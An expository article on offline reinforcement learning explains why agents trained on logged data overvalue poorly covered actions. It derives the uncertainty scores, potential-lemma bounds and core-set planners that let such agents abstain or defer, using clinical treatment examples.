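# Abstaining under uncertainty in offline reinforcement learning

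## Why would an agent that learns from logged data need to refuse to act?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that deals with choosing actions in sequence to collect as much reward as possible. Usually, the learner tries actions, sees what happens and adjusts. In offline reinforcement learning, the learner cannot try actions and must work out a rule for future decisions using only a fixed record of past ones. In *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026) distinguish it from online learning, where the agent gathers its own data as it goes, and from learning with a simulator, which the agent can query about any action in any situation.

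An agent trained on a fixed dataset will eventually have to evaluate an action that the data barely covers. It computes an estimate for every action, however little data it has, and the estimate for this one may well be the highest. Abstaining means not taking that action and leaving the decision to another system or a person.

People accept learning only from logged data because letting an agent experiment can be worse. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025) gives the examples of clinical trials, online education and recommendation systems, where patients, students and users are part of the environment. Nobody has an accurate simulator of a patient, and a half-trained agent that experiments on real patients can do serious harm.

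### States, actions and returns

The standard model of such problems is the Markov decision process (MDP). At each step h, the agent observes a state s and picks an action a. It receives a numerical reward r, and the process moves to a new state s′ with a probability that depends only on s and a. The episode ends after H steps, where H is called the horizon. A policy π assigns each state an action or a probability distribution over actions.

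The return is the sum of the rewards in one episode. Since transitions are random, theorists compare policies by their expected return, written V^π. They usually scale each reward to lie between 0 and 1, so that a return lies between 0 and H. The suboptimality of a policy is the shortfall against a comparison policy π*, usually the best one:

SubOpt(π) = V^π* − V^π.

For example, *Optimizing Loop Diuretic Treatment for Mortality Reduction in Patients With Acute Dyspnea* (Lee, Tang and colleagues, 2025) uses the records of 36,570 hospital stays by patients who needed extra oxygen. The state is the patient's condition on a given day, and the action is whether to give a loop diuretic, a drug that makes the body shed fluid, that day. Decisions run for at most eight days, so H is 8. Every day's reward is 0 except the last, which is +100 if the patient leaves alive and −100 if the patient dies.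 The study also discounts later rewards by 1% a day. A policy with high expected return is therefore roughly one with low mortality.

### The fixed dataset

The offline dataset is a log of episodes that records the state, the action taken, the reward and the next state at each step. The rule that chose those actions is the logged policy, which the learner may not know. *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020) assumes only that the log's rewards and transitions come from the same process that the agent will face. Whoever collected the data may have chosen the actions in any way and left large parts of the problem unexplored.

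Copying the physicians would be an ordinary prediction task, but the agent is meant to do better than the logged decisions, so it must sometimes choose differently. The tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) therefore describes the field as answering counterfactual queries, which are questions about what would have happened under another decision. The 2025 OVISS study, a worked case in *ABC’S of AI*, used data from more than 14,000 patients to learn when to start vasopressin, a drug that raises blood pressure, after the onset of septic shock. The researchers projected lower mortality under the learned timing, with an odds ratio of 0.81. No patient had been treated under that policy, so the figure is an estimate from records of other decisions.

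An online learner also makes estimation errors, but they tend not to last. If it rates a bad action too highly, it takes the action, receives a poor reward and lowers the estimate. *Boosting Offline Reinforcement Learning with Residual Generative Modeling* (2021) identifies this correction as what offline training lacks. An estimate that is too high stays too high and is first tested after deployment. Engineers can run standard online algorithms unmodified on a fixed log, but the resulting policies can fail catastrophically, according to *Active Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026), because bad value estimates lead them into states that the dataset does not contain.

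### Feature vectors and the linear MDP

Without assumptions, a log contains information only about the exact state-action pairs in it. Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, states that no algorithm can reliably infer the consequences of actions wholly absent from the data without further assumptions. The most common extra assumption in the theory is about features.

A feature vector φ(s,a) is a list of d numbers that describes a state and an action together. In the diuretic study the raw description of a patient's day runs to 243 numbers, drawn from vital signs, laboratory results, medication and so on. A linear MDP is a decision process in which a known φ determines everything relevant through weighted sums. In the definition that Jin and colleagues use, at each step h,

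expected reward = φ(s,a)ᵀθ_h, and P_h(s′ | s,a) = φ(s,a)ᵀμ_h(s′),

where the learner knows φ but not the weights θ_h and μ_h. (Jiang and Xie's name for the harder case, in which φ is unknown as well, is a low-rank MDP.)

The definition earns its keep in the next line of algebra. Let V(s′) be any guess at the return still to come from the next state. Then the expected reward plus the expected future return equals

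φ(s,a)ᵀ(θ_h + Σ_s′ μ_h(s′)V(s′)) = φ(s,a)ᵀw_h

for some vector w_h of d numbers. The value of acting is linear in the features whatever V is, and the learner has to estimate only d weights per step, even if there are billions of states. A plain table with one entry for each state-action pair is the special case in which φ has a 1 in the pair's own position and 0 elsewhere.

Linearity lets the learner generalise, but it also changes what it means for the data to cover an action. A simplified version of the treatment records might have four features: how breathless the patient is, how impaired the kidneys are, whether the patient gets the drug, and the product of kidney impairment and drug use. If physicians in the log never gave the drug to anyone with impaired kidneys, the fourth feature is 0 in every row.

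The learner can predict reasonably well for an untreated patient with a new mixture of breathlessness and kidney trouble, because it has seen both features vary, but it cannot do so for a treated patient with impaired kidneys. Any weight on the fourth feature fits the log equally well, and the usual fitting method, which shrinks weights that the data do not determine, will set this one to zero. This assumes that the drug has the same effect in patients with impaired kidneys as in patients with healthy ones. You cannot see this assumption in the predicted value, so a separate uncertainty score has to measure how poorly the logged vectors cover the new patient's vector.

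Lee and colleagues grouped their vectors into 60 discrete states instead of using a linear model. They encountered the same problem, wrong values for state-action pairs that the training data rarely or never contain, and called it extrapolation error.

### Five actions worth the same

Errors on rare actions do harm even though they are as often too low as too high. A multi-armed bandit, the smallest possible decision process, shows why. It has one state and one step, in which the agent picks an action and collects a reward. Jin and colleagues consider a bandit in which every action has a true mean reward of 0 and each observed reward carries random noise with standard deviation 1. The learner estimates each action's mean reward by averaging its logged rewards, so after N observations of an action the estimate has a standard deviation of 1/√N.

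Say there are five actions. The log holds 100 observations of each of the first four and a single observation of the fifth.

| | Actions 1 to 4 | Action 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Times in the log | 100 each | 1 |
| True mean reward | 0 | 0 |
| Standard deviation of the estimate | 0.1 | 1 |
| Chance of having the highest estimate | about 13.5% each | about 46% |

The learner picks the action with the highest estimate. Action 5 is no better than the others, yet its estimate is the highest nearly half the time, and it averages about 0.86 in those cases. Its estimate is also the lowest about as often, but these low estimates don't offset the high ones because the learner never acts on them. Over all possible logs, the estimate of the chosen action averages 0.45, although its true value is 0. More data on the first four actions would barely help, since the average would still be 0.40 with unlimited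 observations of them.

Jin and colleagues call this effect spurious correlation. Write μ for a true mean, μ̂ for its estimate, a* for the best action and â for the one with the highest estimate. The suboptimality splits exactly into

μ(a*) − μ(â) = [μ(a*) − μ̂(a*)] + [μ̂(a*) − μ̂(â)] + [μ̂(â) − μ(â)].

The middle bracket is never positive, because â has the highest estimate. The first averages to zero, because the best action does not depend on which rewards were logged. Only the last bracket is positive on average, even though each estimate is unbiased. The same data produce both the estimates and the choice of â, so the choice correlates with the error.

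In the five-action example, the mistake does no harm because all the actions are equally good. *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (2021) describes a bandit where it does harm. The best action always gives a reward of 1/2, while each of the others gives 1 with probability 1/4 and otherwise nothing. If ten of these other actions appear once each in the log, there is a 94% chance (1 − (3/4)¹⁰) that at least one gave 1 and so looks better than the best action. The learner then picks such an action and averages 1/4 instead of 1/2. The paper also proves that for any loss below 0.3 and any log of at least 500 entries, there is a bandit in which the best action makes up at least 10/11 of the data and picking the highest estimate still loses that much on average. So a log made up almost entirely of good decisions does not rule out a large loss. Picking the highest estimate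 is safe when every action has enough observations, as Jiang and Xie point out, but real logs seldom have that many.

### Errors over many steps

With a longer horizon, the learner works backwards from the last step, where it estimates the reward of each action and takes the maximum. One step earlier, the target for each action is its reward plus that maximum, so the new estimates include the overestimate from the last step. The learner then takes the maximum of these new estimates. *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction* (2025) attributes the gross overvaluation in offline training to taking the maximum over all possible next actions, including those missing from the data. The policy then chooses actions based on these inflated values.

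If the agent faced the five-action bandit eight times in a row, with a separate log for each step, its estimate of the total return would average about 3.6, although the true value would still be 0.

The error in that chain grows only in proportion to H because the agent's choices don't affect where it goes next. In most problems they do, and a wrong choice can take the agent to states with even less logged data. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* illustrates the effect with a result about imitation. A learner receives the optimal action for every state in the log and learns to copy it, with an error rate of ε on states like those. The best possible bound on its expected number of mistakes over an episode grows as H²ε. If the learner can collect new states by following its own policy, and receives the optimal actions there, the bound grows as Hε. For ε = 1% and H = 100, the first bound is 100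 mistakes, or one at every step, and the second is one mistake. The first bound is larger because the learner may reach an unfamiliar state at any of the H steps and then keep making mistakes for the rest of the episode.

The theorem is about copying, but the tutorial presents it as a warning about offline training in general. For methods that learn values, Jin and colleagues extend the three-part split to H steps. The harmful part becomes a sum of H errors, averaged over the states the learned policy visits. They expect it to be worse than in the bandit because a log is less likely to contain enough visits to every state and action.

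### Lowering the estimate or refusing

An agent can handle sparse data in two broad ways. A pessimistic agent subtracts more from an action's estimated value when it has less data on that action, so one lucky observation no longer makes an action look best. An agent that abstains rules out actions that the data cover poorly, and if no acceptable action remains, it passes the decision to a fallback, such as a physician.

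In *Policy Learning with Abstention*, Sawarni, Jin and colleagues (2025) argue that existing methods for learning treatment rules force a decision even when the evidence is weak. For each patient, their policies can recommend treatment, recommend no treatment, or defer to an expert or a safe default.

An agent that refuses for this reason lacks the knowledge to judge whether the action is good or bad. In the toy records, the diuretic might be exactly right for patients with impaired kidneys, but the log doesn't contain enough evidence to tell. By contrast, if an action has a thousand entries and dreadful results, the agent has ample data on it and avoids it because its estimated value is low. *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) identifies epistemic uncertainty in poorly covered regions as the field's key difficulty. Epistemic uncertainty is the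 part of uncertainty that comes from missing data and that more data would remove.

Other writers use "abstention" more broadly. *AgentAbstain* (2026), which tests agents built on language models, counts an agent as abstaining when it withholds an action because the result would be incorrect, harmful or "epistemically unjustified". Only the last of these grounds concerns coverage. The policy of Lee and colleagues defers to clinicians in 36 of its 60 states because the estimated outcome there differs little whether or not the drug is given. An agent that abstains because it lacks data would have no basis for such an estimate.

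## How can the agent tell that an action lies outside its data?

In a linear MDP, the regression that estimates the values also gives an uncertainty score u(s,a), which measures how poorly the data cover an action. Computing it requires only the logged feature vectors and the action's own feature vector.

### The error of a ridge regression

Fix a step h, and let V be the estimate of the return from the next step onwards. The log holds K transitions for step h, one from each episode. For the i-th of them, write φ_i for the feature vector and y_i = r_i + V(s′_i) for the reward plus the estimated future return. In a linear MDP the expected value of y_i is linear in the features, so

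y_i = φ_iᵀw + ε_i,

where w is an unknown weight vector and ε_i is noise, the luck in the reward and in the next state. The learner estimates w by ridge regression, which chooses the ŵ that minimises

Σ_i (y_i − φ_iᵀŵ)² + λ‖ŵ‖².

Here ‖ŵ‖ is the length of ŵ, and λ is a positive number that the designer picks. The second term pulls the weights towards zero and gives the problem a unique solution even if the data leave some weights undetermined. That solution is

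ŵ = Λ⁻¹ Σ_i φ_i y_i, with Λ = Σ_i φ_iφ_iᵀ + λI,

where I is the identity matrix. The d × d matrix Λ is the data matrix.

Now take any feature vector φ, logged or not. Substituting the formula for y_i into ŵ gives the prediction error at φ:

φᵀw − φᵀŵ = λφᵀΛ⁻¹w − φᵀΛ⁻¹ Σ_i φ_iε_i.

The first term is the regularisation error, which comes from shrinking the weights and would exist even if the log had no noise. The second term is the noise error.

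Both have the form φᵀΛ⁻¹x for some vector x, so the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality applies. It states that the inner product of two vectors is at most the product of their lengths, and it also holds for the modified length ‖x‖_Λ⁻¹ = √(xᵀΛ⁻¹x):

|φᵀΛ⁻¹x| ≤ ‖φ‖_Λ⁻¹ · ‖x‖_Λ⁻¹.

The first factor on the right is the uncertainty score, also called the elliptical norm:

u(s,a) = √(φ(s,a)ᵀ Λ⁻¹ φ(s,a)).

Adding λI makes every eigenvalue of Λ at least λ, so ‖w‖_Λ⁻¹ is at most ‖w‖/√λ. Putting the two terms together,

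|φᵀw − φᵀŵ| ≤ (√λ‖w‖ + ‖Σ_i φ_iε_i‖_Λ⁻¹) · u(s,a).

The bracket is the same for every action. If β is at least as large as the bracket, the prediction error is at most β·u(s,a). Jin and colleagues use this argument to bound the errors of value estimates in linear MDPs.

### How large β has to be

Nobody observes the noise, so β has to come from a probability bound. The standard one is due to Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári (2011), in *Improved Algorithms for Linear Stochastic Bandits*. They assume that the noise is R-sub-Gaussian, which means roughly that large values are no more likely than under a normal distribution with standard deviation R. Rewards between 0 and 1 satisfy this with R = 1/2. They also assume a known limit B on the length of w. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the choice

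β = √λ·B + R√(2 log(det(Λ)^½ / (δ·det(λI)^½)))

is large enough for every φ at once. The determinant det(Λ) is the product of the eigenvalues, and it makes β grow only slowly with the data. If no feature vector is longer than 1, the second term is at most R√(2 log(1/δ) + d log(1 + K/λ)). Along a direction that the log keeps covering, u shrinks like 1/√K, so the error bound still goes to zero.

The proof is short. Write Z for Σ_i φ_iε_i and fix a vector ν. The quantity

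exp(νᵀZ/R − ½νᵀ(Λ − λI)ν)

starts at 1 when the log is empty, and each new observation multiplies it by a factor whose mean is at most 1. Its own mean is therefore at most 1. Averaging it over a normally distributed ν with covariance I/λ preserves this property, and the average has an exact formula:

(det(λI)/det(Λ))^½ · exp(‖Z‖²_Λ⁻¹ / 2R²).

By Markov's inequality, a non-negative quantity with mean at most 1 exceeds 1/δ with probability at most δ. Solving for ‖Z‖_Λ⁻¹ gives the second term of β. An earlier paper by the same three authors, *Online Least Squares Estimation with Self-Normalized Processes* (2011), gives the full proof. *Direction-Aware Offline-to-Online Learning in Linear Contextual Bandits* (2026) still relies on the same inequality.

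Probabilists call such a bound self-normalised, because the matrix used to measure Z is built from the same vectors as Z. The proof does not require the logged actions to be independent. A physician may have changed her prescribing after a run of bad outcomes, and the bound still holds as long as the noise in each new outcome has mean zero given everything before it. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues point out that several earlier papers on online learning overlooked this dependence and made mistakes as a result.

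With more than one step there is a further difficulty. The estimate V comes from the same log as the transitions, so the noise in y_i no longer has mean zero once V is known. Jin and colleagues get round this by proving the bound simultaneously for a fine grid of functions that V could be close to. The logarithm of the number of grid points grows as d², which raises β from the order of √d·H to

β = c·dH√(log(2dHK/ξ)),

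where ξ is the probability of failure and c is a constant that they leave unspecified.

β can also be smaller, of order √d·H up to logarithms, if the learner divides the episodes into H groups and uses a different group for each step, so that V is independent of the data in the current regression. Each regression then has only K/H episodes, which raises the scores by a factor of about √H. Splitting the data is worthwhile if H is well below d. With 243 features and 8 steps, as in the diuretic study, β falls by a factor of about 16 and the scores rise by a factor of about 3.

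### An example in two dimensions

Suppose a one-step problem has two features, and the log holds 100 copies of (1, 0) and 4 copies of (0, 1). With λ = 1, the data matrix has 101 and 5 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so the score of a vector (a, b) is √(a²/101 + b²/5).

The formula gives β ≈ 2.75 for turning scores into error bounds if rewards lie between 0 and 1, w has length at most 1, and we allow a 5% chance of failure.

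| Feature vector | Times in the log | Uncertainty score | Bound on the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 100 | 0.10 | 0.27 |
| (0, 1) | 4 | 0.45 | 1.23 |
| (0.6, 0.8) | 0 | 0.36 | 1.00 |

Only the first bound is informative, since an error bound of 1 or more barely constrains a reward between 0 and 1. The bounds are also pessimistic. At (0, 1), the regularisation error is at most 0.2 and the noise error has a standard deviation of at most 0.2, so a typical error is far below the bound of 1.23. The bound is larger because it has to hold for all vectors at once. The scores are more useful for comparing actions than the bounds are for predicting error size.

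In the third row, (0.6, 0.8) has a lower score than (0, 1), even though the log never contains (0.6, 0.8) and contains (0, 1) four times. This is because the prediction for (0.6, 0.8) depends partly on the first weight, which the data determine well, and multiplies the second by only 0.8.

The same thing happens in any number of dimensions. The data matrix has d perpendicular eigenvectors v_1, …, v_d. The eigenvalue ℓ_j that belongs to v_j is λ plus the sum of the squared components of the logged vectors in that direction, and

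u(s,a)² = Σ_j (φᵀv_j)²/ℓ_j.

So the squared score adds up the squared components of φ, each divided by the amount of data in its direction.

A gate allows an action only if its score is at most a threshold τ. The vectors that pass fill an ellipsoid around the origin. It extends τ√ℓ_j along v_j, so it is longer in directions the data covers better. For τ = 0.4 in the example, the ellipse reaches 4.0 along the first axis and 0.89 along the second, so it contains (0.6, 0.8) but not (0, 1).

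A second ellipsoid contains the weight vectors that remain plausible given the data. It is centred on ŵ and extends β/√ℓ_j along v_j, so it is shortest where the first ellipsoid is longest. The weights can vary little in a direction with many logged examples. In the example, the ellipsoid extends 0.27 for the first weight and 1.23 for the second.

The toy treatment records have no data in the direction of the fourth feature (kidney impairment times drug use), so its eigenvalue is λ however many rows the log has. With λ = 1, the score for a treated patient whose fourth feature is 0.5 is therefore at least 0.5.

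The noise error in this direction is exactly zero because no logged vector has a component there. The regularisation error is 0.5 times the true fourth weight, which is the whole effect that the fitted model omits. For an untreated patient, the fourth feature is 0, so the score can fall towards zero as the log grows.

### Scores as counts

In a plain table with one entry for each state-action pair, Λ is diagonal and each diagonal entry is a count plus λ. If N(s,a) is the number of times the pair appears in the log, then

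u(s,a) = 1/√(N(s,a) + λ).

In the five-action bandit, with λ = 1, the four well-sampled actions score 0.10 and the action observed once scores 0.71. As λ goes to zero, the scores approach 0.1 and 1, which are the standard deviations of the estimates.

*Pessimistic Bootstrapping for Uncertainty-Driven Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes Λ as a pseudo-count for this reason. For a vector of length 1, a dataset containing only copies of that vector would need 1/u² − λ of them to give the same score. For (0.6, 0.8) this number is 6.6, so the 104 observations in the example determine its value about as well as six or seven direct observations would.

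Bai and colleagues also prove a Bayesian version. If each weight has a normal prior with mean 0 and variance 1/λ, and the noise is normal with variance 1, then u² is the posterior variance of the predicted value. When a neural network replaces the fixed features, they estimate u from how much the predictions of several networks differ.

Jin and colleagues connect the score to the information gained from one more observation at φ, which would reduce the entropy of the weights by ½log(1 + u²). In the example, a fifth copy of (0, 1) would lower that vector's score from 0.45 to 0.41, whereas another copy of (1, 0) would change almost nothing.

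Logged vectors usually have small scores. The squared score of a logged vector is its ridge leverage score, which measures its influence on the fit. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, notes that these leverage scores add up to an "effective dimension". Their sum is 100/101 + 4/5 ≈ 1.79 in the example and can never exceed d. The average squared score in a log of K vectors is therefore at most d/K, which also limits how many vectors can point in unfamiliar directions.

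### Never logged and poorly covered

An action can lie outside the data in two senses. It may lie outside the support, meaning the logged policy never takes it in that state, or outside the well-covered span, meaning its feature vector has a large component in a direction where the log has little data.

A density test estimates how often the log would contain a given state-action pair and rejects the pair if the estimate is too low. In the example, such a test rejects (0.6, 0.8) and accepts (0, 1) if four observations are enough. But the linear gate with τ = 0.4 accepts (0.6, 0.8) and rejects (0, 1).

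Jiang and Xie compare the two ideas for whole policies. The older measure of coverage divides how often a policy visits each pair by how often the log contains it, and takes the largest ratio. For a policy that always picks (0.6, 0.8), this ratio is infinite. The linear measure divides the mean squared component of the feature vectors in each direction under the policy by the same quantity in the log, and again takes the largest ratio, which is about 17 for this policy. The error bound grows with the square root of that ratio, so the 104 observations give about the same bound as six direct ones. This agrees with the pseudo-count, apart from a small effect of λ.

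Even when an action's features lie in the span of the logged features, the estimate for that action could still be very poor. For example, one copy each of (1, 0) and (0, 1) spans the plane, but that is only two data points. *A Tutorial* (2025), an introduction to the theory, therefore requires that the logged features span the space and adds a condition on the smallest eigenvalue of the feature matrix. That condition applies to the whole dataset, whereas the score is computed separately for each action, so an agent can use a dataset with gaps and refuse only the actions that fall into them.

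Some theorems about whole policies need even less coverage. *The Role of Inherent Bellman Error in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) measures how well a policy's average feature vector at each step lines up with the directions in the data. A policy that chose (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8) equally often would average (0.6, 0), which scores only 0.06. Errors in the second weight would cancel in the policy's estimated return but not in a decision between the two actions, so a gate has to test each action by itself.

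The linear MDP assumption justifies accepting a pair that nobody has logged. It makes the expected reward at (0.6, 0.8) equal to 0.6 times the expected reward at (1, 0) plus 0.8 times that at (0, 1), so data on the two logged vectors are also data on the third. In problems with more than one step, the next-state probabilities combine in the same way. Because probabilities must sum to 1, the coefficients in a mixture of two valid pairs must then also sum to 1, as in (0.5, 0.5), which scores 0.23. Assuming only that a policy's values are linear is not enough. *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?* (2020) proves a hardness result for that case even when the data cover the features well.

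Modi, Jiang and colleagues (2017), in *Markov Decision Processes with Continuous Side Information*, show a drawback of assuming less. Their online learner treats a series of patients, each described by a vector of baseline measurements. In their first setting, they assume only that similar patients respond similarly. The algorithm divides the space of measurements into small balls and marks a state-action pair as known in a ball once it has enough observations of that pair from patients in the ball.

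The number of balls of radius r grows roughly as 1/r^d, where d is the number of measurements. At r = 0.1, that is roughly a hundred balls for two measurements and ten billion for ten. Modi and colleagues prove that any algorithm in this setting needs data at least in proportion to the number of balls. In their second setting, each patient's responses are a weighted mixture of d basic patterns, with the patient's measurements as weights, so every observation helps with every patient, including those unlike anyone seen before.

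A density test is safer for someone who doubts the linear model, but it also rules out good actions. Bai and colleagues observe that methods that keep the agent close to the logged policy tend to avoid actions near the data but not in it. An uncertainty penalty is small for such actions, so the agent can still choose one if its estimated value is high.

### No rewards in the score

The formula for u contains no rewards, so an analyst could compute every score before anyone recorded an outcome. This protects the gate from spurious correlation, because a lucky reward that raises an action's estimated value cannot lower its uncertainty score.

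The score also cannot reveal that the linear model is wrong. Suppose the two features are the doses of two drugs, and the log holds 10,000 patients who received only the first and 10,000 who received only the second. With λ = 1, the combination (0.6, 0.8) has a score of 0.01, and almost any gate would allow it. If the drugs are toxic together, the prediction may be badly wrong, and adding more patients on single drugs would only lower the score further. Multiplying by β does not help, because the derivation of β assumes that y_i equals φ_iᵀw plus noise.

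If the designer adds the product of the two doses as a third feature, the score rises to 0.48, because that product is 0 throughout the log and 0.48 for the combination. The score therefore depends on the designer's choice of features, even when the data and the patient stay the same.

*PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* recommends a separate check of the linear model. The analyst fits the weights on some of the data and measures the errors on the rest. Each error is the difference between the predicted value and the sum of the reward and the predicted value of the next state. The survey's example is a pole balanced on a moving cart, with the positions and speeds as features. Large errors when the pole is nearly horizontal would show that the linear model fails there.

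In offline learning, though, the held-out data come from the same log as the training data. If no patient in that log received both drugs, the check could give a perfect result without testing the combination.

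## How many unfamiliar directions can there be, and what is a core set?

If an agent could try an action with a high uncertainty score and add its feature vector to the data matrix, the scores of similar vectors would fall. Each vector has only d entries, so an agent that kept doing this would eventually run out of unfamiliar vectors. The elliptical potential lemma bounds how many it could add before then.

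### The elliptical potential lemma

Suppose feature vectors φ_1, φ_2, …, φ_n arrive one at a time, none of them longer than 1. The data matrix starts as Λ_0 = λI, and each vector joins it after receiving its score:

u_t² = φ_tᵀ Λ_{t−1}⁻¹ φ_t, then Λ_t = Λ_{t−1} + φ_tφ_tᵀ.

The lemma states that

Σ_t min(1, u_t²) ≤ 2 log(det Λ_n / det Λ_0) ≤ 2d log(1 + n/(dλ)).

The sum on the left has n terms, but the limit on the right grows only with the logarithm of n. Most scores must therefore become small, even if an adversary picks the vectors.

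The proof, which *Optimistic Task Inference for Behavior Foundation Models* (2025) sets out for the first inequality, tracks the determinant of Λ. Write v = Λ_{t−1}^(−½) φ_t, a vector whose squared length is exactly u_t². Then

Λ_t = Λ_{t−1}^½ (I + vvᵀ) Λ_{t−1}^½.

The matrix in the middle stretches space by a factor of 1 + u_t² along v and leaves all perpendicular directions alone, so its determinant is 1 + u_t². Each new vector thus multiplies the determinant of the data matrix by 1 + u_t², and after n vectors

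log(det Λ_n / det Λ_0) = Σ_t log(1 + u_t²).

The first inequality holds because min(1, x) is at most 2 log(1 + x) for every x ≥ 0. For the second, each vector adds its squared length to the sum of the eigenvalues, so this sum is at most dλ + n. The determinant is the product of the eigenvalues, which is largest when they are all equal, so det Λ_n ≤ (λ + n/d)^d.

A geometric argument also shows this. The volume of the gate's ellipsoid is proportional to the square root of det Λ. With a threshold of 1, adding a vector from outside the ellipsoid to the data multiplies the volume by at least √2. Every two such additions therefore at least double the volume, but vectors of length 1 cannot keep it growing that fast for long.

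The lemma is close to the best possible. *The Elliptical Potential Lemma Revisited* (2020) uses it to show that the unsquared scores add up to at most about √(nd log n), and cites a proof that a sequence with a single feature can reach that order.

### Counting the vectors that fail the gate

Now suppose that only vectors with a score above τ join the data, and let m be the number of them. Each one multiplies the determinant by more than 1 + τ², so

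(1 + τ²)^m < (1 + m/(dλ))^d.

The left side grows exponentially in m and the right side only as a power of it, so m cannot be large. Yin, Hao and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Local Planning with Linear Function Approximation*, turn this into an explicit formula. Take logarithms, assume m > d, and write x for mτ²/(d(1 + τ²)). Two standard inequalities, log(1 + y) ≥ y/(1 + y) and log x ≤ x/e, then give

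x < x/e + log(1 + 1/τ²) + log(1 + 1/λ),

and solving for m yields

m < (e/(e − 1)) · ((1 + τ²)/τ²) · d · (log(1 + 1/τ²) + log(1 + 1/λ)).

For d = 10, τ² = 1 and λ = 0.01, the formula gives a limit of about 168, while solving the original inequality numerically gives 99. The table compares both limits with a simple sequence of length-1 vectors along the ten axes, each repeated as many times as the gate rejects it.

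| Squared threshold τ² | Vectors along the axes | Numerical limit | Explicit formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 99 | 168 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 962 | 1,220 |
| 0.01 | 1,000 | about 11,700 | about 14,700 |

A sequence chosen to be difficult can come much closer to the limit. Suppose the threshold is 1 and the first vector lies along the first axis, with a length just over 0.1. Its squared score is just over 1, so it joins the data and doubles the eigenvalue from 0.01 to 0.02. A vector slightly longer than √0.02 then also fails the gate and doubles the eigenvalue again. The eigenvalue can double seven times before the next vector would have to be longer than 1. Repeating this on every axis gives 70 rejected vectors, against a limit of 99. A smaller λ allows more doublings, which is where the term log(1 + 1/λ) comes from.

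The formula does not depend on the number of states or steps. Adding familiar vectors to the data doesn't matter either. *Bilinear Exponential Family of MDPs* (2022) proves a similar limit for that case, using the fact that extra data can only lower the scores. In *Improved Algorithms for Contextual Dynamic Pricing* (2024), the same kind of count limits how many rounds a seller spends estimating demand.

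### Regression that can answer "I don't know"

The number of unfamiliar directions matters most to a learner that receives the correct answer whenever it answers "I don't know". "Knows what it knows", or KWIK, is a framework for such learners. At each step, the learner receives an input and either predicts the output or answers "I don't know", in which case it then observes the output, possibly with noise. With probability at least 1 − δ, every prediction a KWIK algorithm makes must be within ε of the truth, and the number of "I don't know" answers must stay below a polynomial in the size of the problem.

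Walsh, Szita and colleagues (2009), in *Exploring compact reinforcement-learning representations with linear regression*, gave an early gate of this kind for linear regression. With λ = 1, their learner predicts only if

‖Λ⁻¹φ‖ < α,

and otherwise answers "I don't know", observes the output and adds φ to the data. The left side is not quite the uncertainty score. For a vector of length 1 along an eigenvector of Λ it equals u², and for any vector of length at most 1 it is at least u². Their α therefore works like a squared threshold, and every input that passes has u < √α.

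To guarantee accuracy, the learner splits the allowed error ε equally between regularisation error and noise error. The regularisation error is at most α times the length of the true weight vector. The designer must know an upper bound M on that length, and setting α ≤ ε/(2M) then keeps this error to at most ε/2. The noise error stays below ε/2 with high probability if α is also below a threshold of order ε², up to logarithmic factors.

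Walsh and colleagues bound the number of refusals using the trace of Λ⁻¹, the sum of its eigenvalues, instead of the determinant used in the proof above. The trace starts at d and stays positive. Each "I don't know" lowers it by at least α²/2, so there are fewer than 2d/α² of them. When α is of order ε², this limit is of order d/ε⁴, so halving the permitted error can multiply it by 16.

An online agent uses these answers in the opposite way from a cautious offline one. It assumes that an unknown action gives the highest possible reward, so it tries the action. In a simulated stock-trading task, agents that Walsh and colleagues built on this principle learned good policies sooner than one that used ordinary regression and did not explore. The count also depends on the agent trying the unknown action, because doing so supplies the missing observation.

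### Core sets and Confident MC-LSPI

A planner with a simulator can get the missing observation without risk to patients or machines. Yin and colleagues study planners that may query the simulator only in states they have already reached. This works with any simulator that can save its state and return to it later. Their planner, Confident MC-LSPI (Monte Carlo least-squares policy iteration), maintains a core set, which is a small set of state-action pairs whose features cover the directions encountered so far. It uses only the core set to compute uncertainty scores.

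The planner relies on an assumption about action values. The action value Q^π(s,a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following policy π afterwards. Here episodes have no fixed end, and a reward t steps ahead counts γ^t times its size, where γ is below 1. The number 1/(1 − γ) then plays the part of the horizon. Yin and colleagues assume that every policy π has some weight vector w_π, no longer than a known limit b, such that

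Q^π(s,a) = φ(s,a)ᵀw_π for all s and a.

Every linear MDP satisfies this assumption, because values in a linear MDP are linear for any V, including a policy's true value. *Efficient Planning in Combinatorial Action Spaces* (Tkachuk, Bakhtiari and colleagues, 2023) points out that the converse is false. The weaker assumption does not directly constrain transition probabilities, and adding more features can never break it.

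The action values must be linear for every policy, though. If they are linear only for the best policy, the number of simulator queries a planner needs may grow exponentially with d or with the horizon. *Computational Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Partial q^π-Realizability* (2025) finds that planning is also computationally hard when linearity holds for only a limited class of policies.

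With a squared threshold of 1, the planner works as follows:

1. It starts the core set with actions available in the initial state, adding each one that fails the gate.
2. It picks an arbitrary starting policy.
3. From every pair in the core set, it simulates many runs, called rollouts. Each rollout takes the core action and then follows the current policy for a fixed number of steps. In every state on the way, the planner computes the score of every available action, including those the policy would not choose.
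4. If any action fails the gate, the planner adds that state-action pair to the core set, discards its value estimates and goes back to step 2.
5. If all rollouts finish, their average return estimates the action value of each core pair. A ridge regression on these estimates predicts the value of all other pairs. The new policy picks the action with the highest prediction in each state, and the planner returns to step 3 with it.
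6. After a set number of policies without a new discovery, it outputs the last one.

Step 3 has to check even the actions the policy would not choose, because step 5 compares all actions. Otherwise, an unchecked action with an inflated estimate could win the comparison, as the rarely tried action did in the five-action bandit.

The planner always stops, because every restart adds one pair to the core set and the determinant argument limits the set's size. With d = 10 and λ = 0.01, the set can have at most 168 pairs.

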